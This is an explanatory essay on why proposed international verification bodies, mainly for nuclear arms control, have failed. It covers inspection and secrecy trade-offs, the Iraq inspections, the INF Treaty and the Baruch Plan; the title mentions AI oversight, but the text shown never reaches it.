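# Why proposed international verification bodies fail, and what this implies for AI oversight

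## What a verification body does and how one can fail

When governments agree to limit a dangerous technology, each wants to know whether the others are keeping to the limit. Verification means gathering evidence about what a party does and judging whether it is keeping the agreement. Two governments can verify each other's compliance, but a larger group usually gives the work to a verification body, an international organisation with its own staff and a mandate to monitor and report on compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, does this for civilian nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has done it for chemical weapons since 1997.

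Governments have proposed other bodies of this kind since 1946. Several of the most ambitious never opened, and some that did open have since closed. People who want a comparable body for artificial intelligence need to know why the earlier attempts failed, which is harder to establish than it looks.

### From declaration to referral

Verification usually starts with a declaration. According to *Verification and implementation*, a Nonproliferation eLearning course, each party hands over an inventory of its weapons, facilities and delivery systems. Declarations are useful even when nobody trusts them, because an undeclared weapon then counts as a violation. For example, once a government has stated that a base holds forty missiles, a forty-first breaks the agreement.

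The next step is monitoring, the gathering of evidence. Much of it is done from a distance, with satellites that photograph bases, seismic sensors that pick up underground explosions, and radiation detectors that register undeclared nuclear work. A state can do some monitoring without the other side's cooperation, by satellite, seismograph or espionage. This is called unilateral monitoring (treaties use the phrase "national technical means"). *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first US–Soviet agreements on strategic missiles, in 1972, relied on it entirely.

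In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors enter a place that the inspected state controls. A baseline inspection establishes the starting inventory, routine inspections follow a schedule, and a challenge inspection responds to a suspected violation. The rules can be very detailed. START I, the 1991 treaty that limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 strategic warheads each, had a 74-page inspection protocol, which among other things let each side monitor the perimeter of the other's missile factories. The treaty had no verification body, and the two governments sent their own inspectors.

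Somebody must then judge whether the evidence shows a violation. Sixteen government experts, including an American, a Russian and a Chinese, agreed on a definition of verification for the United Nations (2007) as the "collection, collation and analysis of information" to judge whether a party meets its obligations. The evidence seldom settles the matter by itself. A gap in the inventory may come from a secret programme or from a clerk's mistake. The same experts warned that where equipment has both civilian and military uses, inspectors may miss a violation or be unable to confirm that what they found is illicit. When there are only two parties, there may also be no one to settle a dispute between them. The United States and Russia accused each other of violating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, their joint commission could not resolve the dispute, and the treaty collapsed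 in 2019.

The last step is referral, in which the body reports the matter to whoever can respond. The IAEA's board, for example, can report a state to the UN Security Council, which then decides whether to impose sanctions. Verification ends with the report, and governments are responsible for enforcement, meaning the pressure or punishment that comes afterwards. Inspectors can catch a violation promptly and governments may still do nothing, but people often confuse verification with enforcement and blame the inspectors for that inaction.

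Besides catching violations, verification is meant to deter would-be violators and build confidence among the parties, according to *Arms Control Verification*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. UNIDIR compares verification to checking tickets on a train. The comparison works well for deterrence, because an inspector who checks only one carriage in ten still leads many passengers to buy tickets.

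### Four points at which a proposal can fail

Governments may reject a verification body outright, as the Soviet Union did with the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for an international authority over atomic energy. They may negotiate and then give up, as they did in 2001 with a protocol that would have added inspections to the ban on biological weapons. They may sign a treaty that does not take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 still has not, although a preparatory commission already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations for it. Or they may set up a body and later close it. The Security Council created a commission in 1991 to verify the disarmament of Iraq, replaced it in 1999 and ended the successor's mandate in 2007.

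Most of these cases can be called stillborn regimes, meaning sets of rules and institutions that somebody seriously proposed but that never came into force or collapsed soon after they began. The four outcomes can overlap. The UN Atomic Energy Commission, where the Americans presented the Baruch Plan, kept debating where inspectors could go and what they could measure until 1949, so "rejected" describes how the plan ended but not how long that took. Closure doesn't always mean failure, since members sometimes close an organisation because it has finished its job.

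These are the main cases, by date.

| Dates | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1952 | Baruch Plan, UN Atomic Energy Commission | The Soviet Union rejected the plan; the commission stopped work in 1949 and the UN dissolved it in 1952 |
| 1957– | IAEA | In operation |
| 1958–1963 | Talks on a complete nuclear test ban | No agreement on inspections; a partial ban without them |
| 1987–2019 | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Inspections took place; the treaty later collapsed |
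| 1991–2007 | UN commissions for Iraq | The Security Council closed them |
| 1993–2002 | START II, a further US–Russian reduction treaty | Both governments signed; it never took effect |
| 1995–2001 | Protocol to the biological weapons ban | Negotiations ended without a text |
| 1996– | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Open for signature since 1996; not in force |
| 1997– | OPCW | In operation |
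| 2015– | UN norms for state conduct in cyberspace | Voluntary, with no verification body |

### Which absences need explaining

Political scientists have mostly studied existing agreements, but *International Nonregimes* (Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues, 2007) examines policy areas that lack one. In political science, a regime is a set of rules that governments have agreed on for a policy area. A nonregime is a policy area in which at least three countries have their own policies but no multilateral agreement coordinates them.

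That definition by itself lets in far too much, because nobody needs an explanation for the lack of a world treaty on street litter. So they added a test. An absence deserves explaining if governments could all gain from an agreement and at least one more condition favours it. Public debate might treat an agreement as desirable, for instance, or campaigners in many countries might press for one, or the most powerful state might want it. (The Baruch Plan passes easily, since the most powerful state proposed it.)

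Their case of tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons shows how the test works. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced unilateral reductions, because the break-up of the Soviet Union could have left many of these weapons outside military control, and Mikhail Gorbachev did the same. Both sides stood to gain, but neither declared how many weapons it had or was legally bound to make the cuts, and nobody checked. From 1998 onwards a number of states without nuclear weapons asked for a firmer arrangement, which meets the second condition, but no treaty followed. Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the problem. Undetected cheating would be dangerous, so a treaty would need elaborate verification, and the states that wanted one had no threat or promise strong enough to persuade the United States or Russia. Their explanation is tentative, as they say, but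 most of the history that follows fits the same pattern, in which states share an interest in a limit but not in the means of checking it.

Dimitrov and colleagues also sort nonregimes by how far governments got. In type A, no one has started formal negotiations, as with coral reefs. In type B, efforts began and stalled, as with tactical nuclear weapons. In type C, governments tried, failed and dropped the subject. The biological weapons protocol looks like type C if one treats it as a separate agreement. Bodies that governments built and then closed fall outside the scheme, because Dimitrov and colleagues count even an ineffective regime as a regime.

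Governments may also deliberately create a body that cannot work. After a decade of failed talks about a forest treaty, they created the United Nations Forum on Forests, which first met in 2001. Dimitrov, who sat in on its sessions, saw opponents of a treaty strip the forum of any power to make policy so that it could not interfere with them. Supporters of a treaty helped, because a useless forum would strengthen the case for a real convention. In later work he called such bodies "empty institutions". A verification body could likewise have a headquarters and a budget but no right to visit any site, and a list of failures that included only bodies that had closed would omit it.

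### How often international organisations die

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021), in *What kills international organisations*, examined 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2006 and found that 216 of them, nearly two in five, no longer existed by 2016. The study included only organisations with a written charter, at least three member states and their own administration. An organisation counted as having ended if its treaty had expired, its members had dissolved it, another organisation had replaced or absorbed it, or it had fallen into disuse, usually for ten years or more. External shocks, such as wars and depressions, were a leading immediate cause. Security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, and organisations were most at risk in their first three decades.

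The total depends heavily on what counts as a death. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, started from a dataset that does not count replacement or merger as death. In it, 140 of 534 organisations (26 per cent) had died. Only 10 per cent of major organisations (those with a large membership, strong legal powers or at least fifty staff) had died, against 33 per cent of minor ones. A verification body with inspectors and laboratories would almost certainly be a major organisation, so the 10 per cent figure is the better guide to its prospects once it is running.

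Neither count is much help in estimating whether a proposed verification body will ever operate. Such datasets cover only organisations that were created, so they omit the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan and the organisation that the biological weapons protocol would have set up. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's definition also excludes the Iraq commissions, because they rested on Security Council resolutions and had no founding treaty. The failure rate for proposals must be higher than these death rates for organisations, since it also includes every body that was never built.

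### What a collection of failures can prove

Dimitrov and colleagues complained that their own field had no control group. Scholars looked at successful treaties, found features that the treaties shared, and concluded that those features produce treaties. They give the example of networks of scientific experts, which many studies credit with a critical role in environmental agreements. The same kind of network was active on coral reefs, but no agreement followed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni similarly criticizes research on why NATO outlived the Cold War, because it seldom compares NATO with alliances that did not survive. This mistake is called selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because of how they ended and then trying to learn from them why things end that way.

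A study of failed verification bodies runs the same risk in reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments have proposed twenty bodies, of which twelve failed and eight opened. A historian who reads only the files of the twelve failures finds that generals objected in nine cases that inspectors would see military secrets, and that a great power's legislature was hostile in six. Secrecy looks like the bigger obstacle, but this comparison leaves out the eight bodies that opened.

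| Condition | Failed | Opened | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generals objected on grounds of secrecy | 9 | 6 | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| No such objection | 3 | 2 | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Legislature hostile | 6 | 0 | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Legislature not hostile | 6 | 8 | 6 of 14 (43%) |

The generals objected to nearly every proposal, and proposals failed at the same rate whether the generals objected or not. Among the failed proposals, hostility in the legislature was less common than objections from generals, but proposals that met it failed more often. The historian could not have learned this from the twelve files. Twenty cases would not prove that legislative hostility caused the failures, since something else might have caused both, but they would at least point the inquiry in the right direction.

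A condition is necessary if no verification body opens without it, and sufficient if a body always opens with it. One failure in which the condition was present is enough to show that it was not sufficient. Failures alone cannot show that it was necessary. That requires checking that every body that opened had it, and a single body that opened without it refutes the claim. Dimitrov and colleagues warn in a footnote that even if a condition is necessary, many failures will have had it, since they may have failed for some other reason. A claim that an obstacle such as military secrecy always blocks inspection can be refuted by finding a body that inspects military secrets anyway.

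Failures leave a record of the process, which a table of cases cannot provide. Minutes, cables and drafts show who objected, when, and what they asked for in exchange. If a delegation accepted every clause but one and walked out over that one, the clause is a more likely cause of the failure than any factor found through correlation. But delegations give reasons that suit them, and a government that dislikes a treaty on principle may complain about the number of inspections instead.

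The worst difficulty is that a failure may have had several causes, each sufficient on its own. Historians and philosophers call such an event overdetermined. Dimitrov and colleagues list at least seven obstacles to a forest treaty, including American opposition, logging interests, the uneven spread of forests between countries and poor evidence that deforestation in one country harms another. To test whether a given cause mattered, they recommend imagining history with as few facts changed as possible and asking whether the outcome would have been different. But if American opposition and the logging interests were each enough to block the treaty, removing either one would leave the outcome unchanged, and the test would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. Someone designing a new body may therefore study an old failure, correctly identify an obstacle, remove it, and still fail because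 of another.

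## Inspections that reveal compliance also reveal secrets

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit their arms mainly because they fear inspectors would see military secrets. To confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles, an inspector has to go inside, and may come out knowing how to attack it. The transparency-security trade-off is the conflict between showing enough to prove compliance and showing so much that a rival gains a military advantage.

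### Why fear of cheating is not enough

The theory starts from the cost of weapons. In 2016 governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces, 2.2 per cent of what the world produced. Each state arms to strengthen its position in disputes with others. If two rivals negotiated the outcome that arming would lead to anyway, both would save the money. Yet rivals seldom reach such agreements. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

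Coe and Vaynman think that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for these failures, explains less than it seems to. A government can't easily prove how hard it would fight, but it can prove how many missiles it has by letting the other side look. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they would catch a violation at once, and the other government could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so neither side would need to trust the other. Inspectors also cost very little compared with armies, so money is not the obstacle. Fear of cheating therefore explains why governments demand inspections, but not why a government that means to comply would refuse them.

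They argue that an agreement has to meet two requirements at once. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, and what the monitor learns must not make it worthwhile to attack or out-arm the inspected state. The second requirement gives honest governments a reason to refuse inspections. In the model, even a state that everyone knows is arming keeps inspectors out, because what they learn could put it at a disadvantage in a war.

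### How much detection deters a cheat

The model has two states, A, which monitors, and B, which might arm. They bargain over something of value, period after period. Under an agreement B promises not to arm, and in exchange A gives B better terms than B could otherwise get. B can break the promise by secretly investing in weapons. If the investment succeeds, the new weapons become public and B can demand more. If it fails, A may or may not detect the attempt. B has no reason to cheat in secret as long as

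δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The values in this table are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Worth of a payoff next period, relative to the same payoff now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret investment produces the weapons | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | to be found |
| S | Total gain from the agreement, compared with having none | 1 |
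| k | Cost to B of one period of investment | 0.1 |
| W | Value to B of its position once it has the weapons | 6 |
| V | Value to B of its position after A catches it and ends the agreement | 2 |

The left side is B's expected loss from cheating. S is the largest reward A can offer B for complying, and B loses it if the weapons appear (probability λ) or if the attempt fails and A detects it (probability τ(1 − λ)). The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost.

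With these values the right side is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 4, or 0.62. The left side is 0.18 + 0.72τ, so τ must be at least 0.44/0.72, about 0.61. If satellites and spies already achieve that detection rate, the two states can make an agreement without inspectors. If B arms slightly faster, so that λ is 0.25 with everything else unchanged, the right side rises to 0.80, the left side becomes 0.225 + 0.675τ, and A needs a detection rate of about 0.85.

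Suppose that in the slower case secrecy limits the detection rate to 0.5, because A would learn so much from any closer inspection that it would rather attack. The left side is then 0.54, which is less than 0.62, so B cheats. B would comply at a detection rate of 0.61, but A would attack. No level of inspection satisfies both governments, so they keep arming even though an agreement would have left both better off.

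The limit on inspection comes from a second condition. Write F for what A could get by fighting while B is open to inspectors. An agreement with inspections also requires

1 + δF − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The left side adds up what the two states could get by breaking the agreement openly, A by attacking and B by expelling the inspectors and then arming. This sum must not exceed the total to be divided, which is 10 here. With the values in the table, F can be at most about 7.3. Fighting is worth 7 to A without inspections, so the agreement survives only if the inspectors' discoveries raise that value by no more than about 0.3.

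Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. They assume that each period is so short that a state can do little arming within it. Without that assumption, the agreement in the example fails even with certain detection once λ passes about 0.28, because B is too likely to finish arming before A can react. The assumption is reasonable for battleships, but it would be less reasonable for a weapon that a state could complete between two inspections.

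The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon and the state. Verifying a ban on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for a bomb) requires visits to a few large, slow-working plants. Verifying a ban on turning that material into weapons would require visits to many military bases, because the work is small in scale and easy to disguise as testing of ordinary explosives. Inspections also expose less in a country where civilian firms own the relevant sites and the press already reports on the armed forces.

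### Warships, armies and aircraft between the world wars

The great powers limited their large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. The treaties did not provide for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. Small excesses in tonnage might escape notice but would not matter much.

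Armies and air forces were harder to watch. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify the line between civilian and military production. Inspectors could have helped. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had supervised disarmament inside Germany, and even the French admitted that this had worked. France wanted inspections in any agreement on land or air forces.

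Britain resisted arms inspections. In 1932, the year a general disarmament conference opened in Geneva, the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far Britain's stocks of war material had dwindled. The low level was acceptable only while other countries did not know about it. A year later the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France against German attack in the Locarno treaty of 1925, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French that the guarantee was worthless. American officials worried about what Japanese inspectors would learn of the defences of the Philippines. The conference broke up in 1934 without limits on land or air forces.

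These papers are good evidence because officials wrote them for each other, not for the public. But they fit the model less neatly than Coe and Vaynman suggest. In the model, the monitor exploits the secrets itself, whereas Britain feared losing an ally's confidence. The failure may also have had other sufficient causes. Hitler took Germany out of the conference in October 1933, and British consent to inspections might not have kept it there.

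### Iraq from 1991 to 2007

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council imposed inspections on a defeated Iraq. Resolution 687 ordered the country to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, the resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the lifting of sanctions to disarmament. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with the rest. The two bodies removed most of the prohibited capabilities without full Iraqi cooperation, as the association's director said in *Disarming Iraq*, a panel discussion it organised.

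Inspectors could not show that Iraq had no banned weapons left. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Later that year it secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with the records that could have proved the destruction. It did not admit that it had put biological agents into warheads until after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected in August 1995.

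UNSCOM then began to investigate how Iraq concealed things, and this led it to Saddam's palaces and to the Special Security Organization, which hid weapons programmes but also protected Saddam himself. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites. Saddam had reason to be afraid, because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recordings captured in 2003, Saddam and his advisers discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's security.

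Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. The model leaves out this mistake because it assumes both sides know how much inspection would endanger the host. The Americans largely missed this danger, so the trade-off both blocked the inspections and made Iraq look guilty.

Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998 and did not readmit inspectors until late 2002. Inspectors from the IAEA and UNMOVIC, the commission that had replaced UNSCOM, then had less than four months before the invasion of March 2003. The occupying forces found no active weapons programmes. UNMOVIC had no further role in Iraq before it closed in 2007.

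An international verification body could in principle remove the trade-off, because it can look at everything and tell other governments only whether the state complies. Coe and Vaynman agree, but add that both sides must trust the body to report its findings on compliance and to keep its other discoveries from their enemies. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, likewise say that a third party must be able to keep each state's secrets. UNSCOM had an international mandate and still could not offer Iraq that assurance.

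Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened. Both claims are disputable. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of the same captured records, attributes Iraq's behaviour mainly to Saddam's belief that compliance would never end the sanctions, so each new admission could only bring more punishment. The best evidence for this is that after Kamil defected, Iraqi officials handed over many documents about past programmes because they assumed he had already told the inspectors everything. Fear of a coup does not explain why they had withheld documents about weapons that no longer existed.

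American policy gave Saddam grounds for his belief. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The same study accepts the regime's fear for its survival as an explanation for the later years, especially after 1998. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) adds that the leadership had trouble controlling its subordinates, which made full disclosure even harder.

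The other half of the claim depends on why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides historians into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, a clean inspection report would have removed the public justification for the war but not the motive. The trade-off explains well why inspections could not settle the question after 1995, but it explains the war much less well.

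### The redesigned inspections of 1987

For most of the Cold War, the superpowers made only arms control agreements that didn't need inspectors. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze the numbers of missiles and bombers on both sides, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and Coe and Vaynman's appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* shows that American officials privately considered the inspections unacceptable at home too. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos, and the two governments agreed to limit launchers, which satellites could see, instead of missiles. This comparison supports the theory, but the 1964 freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles and bombers than the United States, which was reason enough to refuse it.

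Satellites could not do the same for intermediate-range missiles, whose mobile launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union rejected them because it saw them as a way for the United States to study its weapons. American officials then began to consider what Soviet inspectors would see in return, including stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Critics called the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have entitled Soviet inspectors to visit a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended against any inspections.

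The INF Treaty, which the two governments signed in December 1987, allowed inspections of declared sites and continuous monitoring at the gates of one missile factory on each side. The Soviet factory posed a problem because it had produced the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and would go on producing the SS-25, which the treaty permitted. The two missiles had the same first stage, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the closed canister as each missile left the factory. The scan showed which missile was inside and very little else. Both sides understood that some violations could still go undetected.

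Soviet leaders had changed their minds about secrecy. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected to inspections of Soviet forces in Europe because foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the divisions were, "all that shame". The political members outvoted him. They had come to think that the army was protecting its own reputation more than the country. By 1987 the chief Soviet negotiator was offering to let Americans inside the missile factories, although the United States had asked only for inspectors at the gates. In the last weeks of the talks, the Americans wanted to keep some of their own sites closed.

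Coe and Vaynman treat the scanner and the change of mind as parts of one development, in which a severe trade-off became mild. They suspect some of the Soviet offers were bluffs. But if most were sincere, the scanner can't have been the main reason for Soviet consent, and the limited inspections probably did at least as much to reassure the Americans.

### Hindsight, domestic politics and superiority

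Akhromeyev's complaint resembles the Admiralty's in 1932. Both services feared that inspectors would expose their weakness. Coe and Vaynman count the British case as a severe trade-off and the Soviet case as a mild one, and they may do so because they know that the first negotiation failed and the second succeeded. They defend these ratings by citing what officials believed at the time, as recorded in cabinet papers, memoirs and Politburo accounts, so they are not simply inferring severity from the outcome. But this evidence does not show that the beliefs came before the decision to seek a treaty, since a leader who already wants one has a motive to decide that the secrets are unimportant. A firmer test would rate the severity of each case before looking at how it ended.

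Earlier scholars, including Nancy Gallagher, saw domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves in Washington disagreed about how likely and how dangerous Soviet cheating was. If inspections had not also revealed secrets, negotiators could have given the hawks all the inspections they wanted, and Moscow would have had no reason to object. This reply addresses only hawks who sincerely wanted more certainty, not those who demanded impossible inspections to prevent a treaty. Coe and Vaynman report in their appendix that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe at home, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame.

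Vaynman herself gives domestic politics a larger role in *Enemies in Agreement*, though more as a cause of agreements than as an obstacle to them. New leaders or public unrest make a rival less sure of its earlier judgment about whether a state would cheat. By her definition, the rival is most uncertain when it thinks the state is equally likely to be strongly or weakly tempted to cheat. As uncertainty rises, states that used to rely on informal understandings hedge by signing formal agreements with light monitoring. States that used to expect cheating may decide that an agreement is worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring.

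The INF Treaty is one of her main cases. In September 1987 President Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and she thinks such doubts probably helped make the treaty possible. The book still counts exposed secrets among the costs of monitoring, but a change of leaders can make an agreement possible even when those costs stay the same. The 2019 model could not represent this because it treated temptations as fixed and known.

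Another objection is that governments want superiority, not restraint. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) shows that states also use negotiations to gain an advantage, and that the Nixon administration combined this aim with others in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, through an agreement with unequal limits. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) argues that arms control is impossible because America's rivals want to overturn the existing order while the United States wants to preserve it. Opposed aims alone do not prove this, since the two states in the model also want opposite things and still gain by not paying for weapons.

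The detection rate A needs depends heavily on the size of that gain. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that today's leaders do not think failing to agree would hurt them much, and that each worries that it will have to make political concessions if it seems too eager. In the model, this means a smaller S. With the other values in the first calculation unchanged, lowering S from 1 to 0.7 raises the detection rate A needs from 0.61 to 0.98. If S is below about 0.69, no inspection is good enough, even if B has no secrets to protect.

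## Who gives up what first: the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was trying to build one. Each government proposed an agreement under which no country would have any. The Americans wanted international controls to be working before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were settled. In a sequencing problem like this one, the parties disagree about who must give something up first, because whoever does is exposed if the other doesn't follow through. This can block an agreement between governments that want the same result, even if inspectors would learn nothing worth hiding.

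### Owning the plants instead of watching them

The American proposal grew out of a State Department study. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, assigned the study to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its main technical adviser. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which they produced, is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

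The consultants first tried to find a way to make inspection work, but concluded that it would not work on its own. Uranium passes through much the same mines and plants whether it ends up in a power station or a bomb, so inspectors at a lawful plant would have to work out what its operators intended. By one estimate, a single plant for separating bomb-grade uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that able scientists would take such dreary work. They also pointed out that an inspectorate that did no research might not recognise a factory built on an unfamiliar principle. Above all, as long as governments ran such plants themselves, each would suspect the others and so have a reason to cheat.

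The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed changing who could own atomic plants. It classed an activity as dangerous if that activity solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting uranium, turning it into fissile material and building the weapon. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made fissile material in quantity, and do all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do the rest under licence, including making radioactive tracers for medicine and running small research reactors and some power stations.

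Under the Baruch Plan, only the Authority could have run an enrichment plant, which would have made violations much easier to judge. An inspector who found a national plant would not have had to ask what it was for. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) explains that mere possession of the plant would have been a violation. Inspectors would still have had to search for hidden mines and factories, but they would not have had to judge the motives of people doing lawful work.

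The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. A government could still seize those on its own soil, but everyone would see it happen, and other countries would have comparable plants on theirs. The consultants thought this would give the other countries time to respond.

Some of the plan's technical assumptions were weak. The licensed power stations were to burn "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would have mixed with other material so that it would not readily explode. The consultants admitted that a skilled team could reverse this with a large effort. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say that the kind of denaturing the plan needed is not technically possible. The plan also relied on uranium being scarce. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, says that by the 1950s prospectors had found so much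 that controlling the mines was no longer workable. An Authority founded in 1947 might have needed a new design within ten years.

The consultants said less about the order of steps. The Authority would take control of raw materials first, then production, and finally explosives. The United States would disclose what it knew in the same order, starting with theory during the negotiations and ending with how to build the bomb. Acheson's committee thought the first disclosures might let a country that needed five years to build a bomb do it in as little as four. The United States could keep making bombs for an unspecified period. If the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would still have plants on its own territory and would be ahead.

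Barnard and colleagues saw the timetable as a separate problem for diplomats. They wrote that it "may be decisive for the acceptability of the international controls" but would not affect whether the controls worked.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority and its monopoly on dangerous activities. He was less definite about who would own the mines, and Zaidi and Dafoe say he shifted mining and refining to private industry. His main addition was punishment for countries that violated the agreement.

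The consultants had been content with a clear warning that left other countries time to act, but Baruch wanted the treaty itself to fix the penalties. His speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so the Soviet Union, like the United States, could veto any penalty against itself. Baruch said there must be no veto "to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy.

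He argued that a long debate in the Security Council could use up the warning time, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Zaidi and Dafoe also find a "hidden U.S. veto" in Baruch's plan. The first step was a survey of uranium deposits, which would have exposed Soviet secrets while the United States gave up little. The Americans could then have abandoned the process with little loss. This describes the plan well, but the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had already put raw materials first and left American bombs and plants until later. Returning to that report would have removed the dispute about punishment but barely changed the dispute about who gave up what first.

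### The two plans side by side

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft convention of eight short articles. The Soviet collection *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986) includes both the draft and the fuller Soviet proposals of June 1947.

| | American plan, June 1946 | Soviet plan, June 1946 | Soviet additions, June 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys and takes control of uranium and thorium | All parties renounce atomic weapons | No change |
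| What the United States gives up | Some theory at once; plants, know-how and bombs in later stages | All its bombs, within three months of the treaty taking effect | Secrecy about its mines and plants |
| What the Soviet Union gives up | Secrecy about its uranium early on; the right to make its own fissile material | The right to make bombs | Secrecy about its mines and plants |
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority | Governments | Governments |
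| Who inspects | The Authority | The convention names nobody | An international commission with its own staff |
| Who punishes | States, with no veto to protect a violator | Each state, under laws passed within six months | The Security Council, on the commission's recommendation |

Along with the Soviet draft convention, Gromyko suggested two committees under the Security Council, one to exchange scientific information and one to see that states kept the agreement. The convention itself, however, would have set a deadline for destroying bombs but no date for admitting inspectors.

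### The talks, from June 1946 to the deadlock

The commission's instructions did not settle who should give up what first. In January the General Assembly had asked it for "effective safeguards by way of inspection and other means", and for work in separate stages, each building confidence for the next, but had not said what the stages should be.

In July, critics complained that Gromyko's plan left every government to punish itself. He answered that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. He added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. But with the veto intact, the Council could never have imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union or the United States.

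The Soviet position on inspection changed that autumn. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet case looked weak because the Soviets seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". Ten days later the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, cabled Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for ignoring control, and suggested adding permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin agreed. The historian David Holloway, who describes these cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, warns that the two men's close attention to the issue does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

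On 5 December Baruch submitted the recommendations he wanted in the commission's report. Gromyko (1946) sent Moscow the text in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*. The recommendations repeated that permanent members should not use the veto to protect a violator. They also gave the commission the power to decide when each stage was complete and the next could begin. This power has attracted less comment than the veto, but it mattered at least as much to the order of steps. The Soviet Union could be outvoted in the commission, so other governments would have decided when the United States had to give something up.

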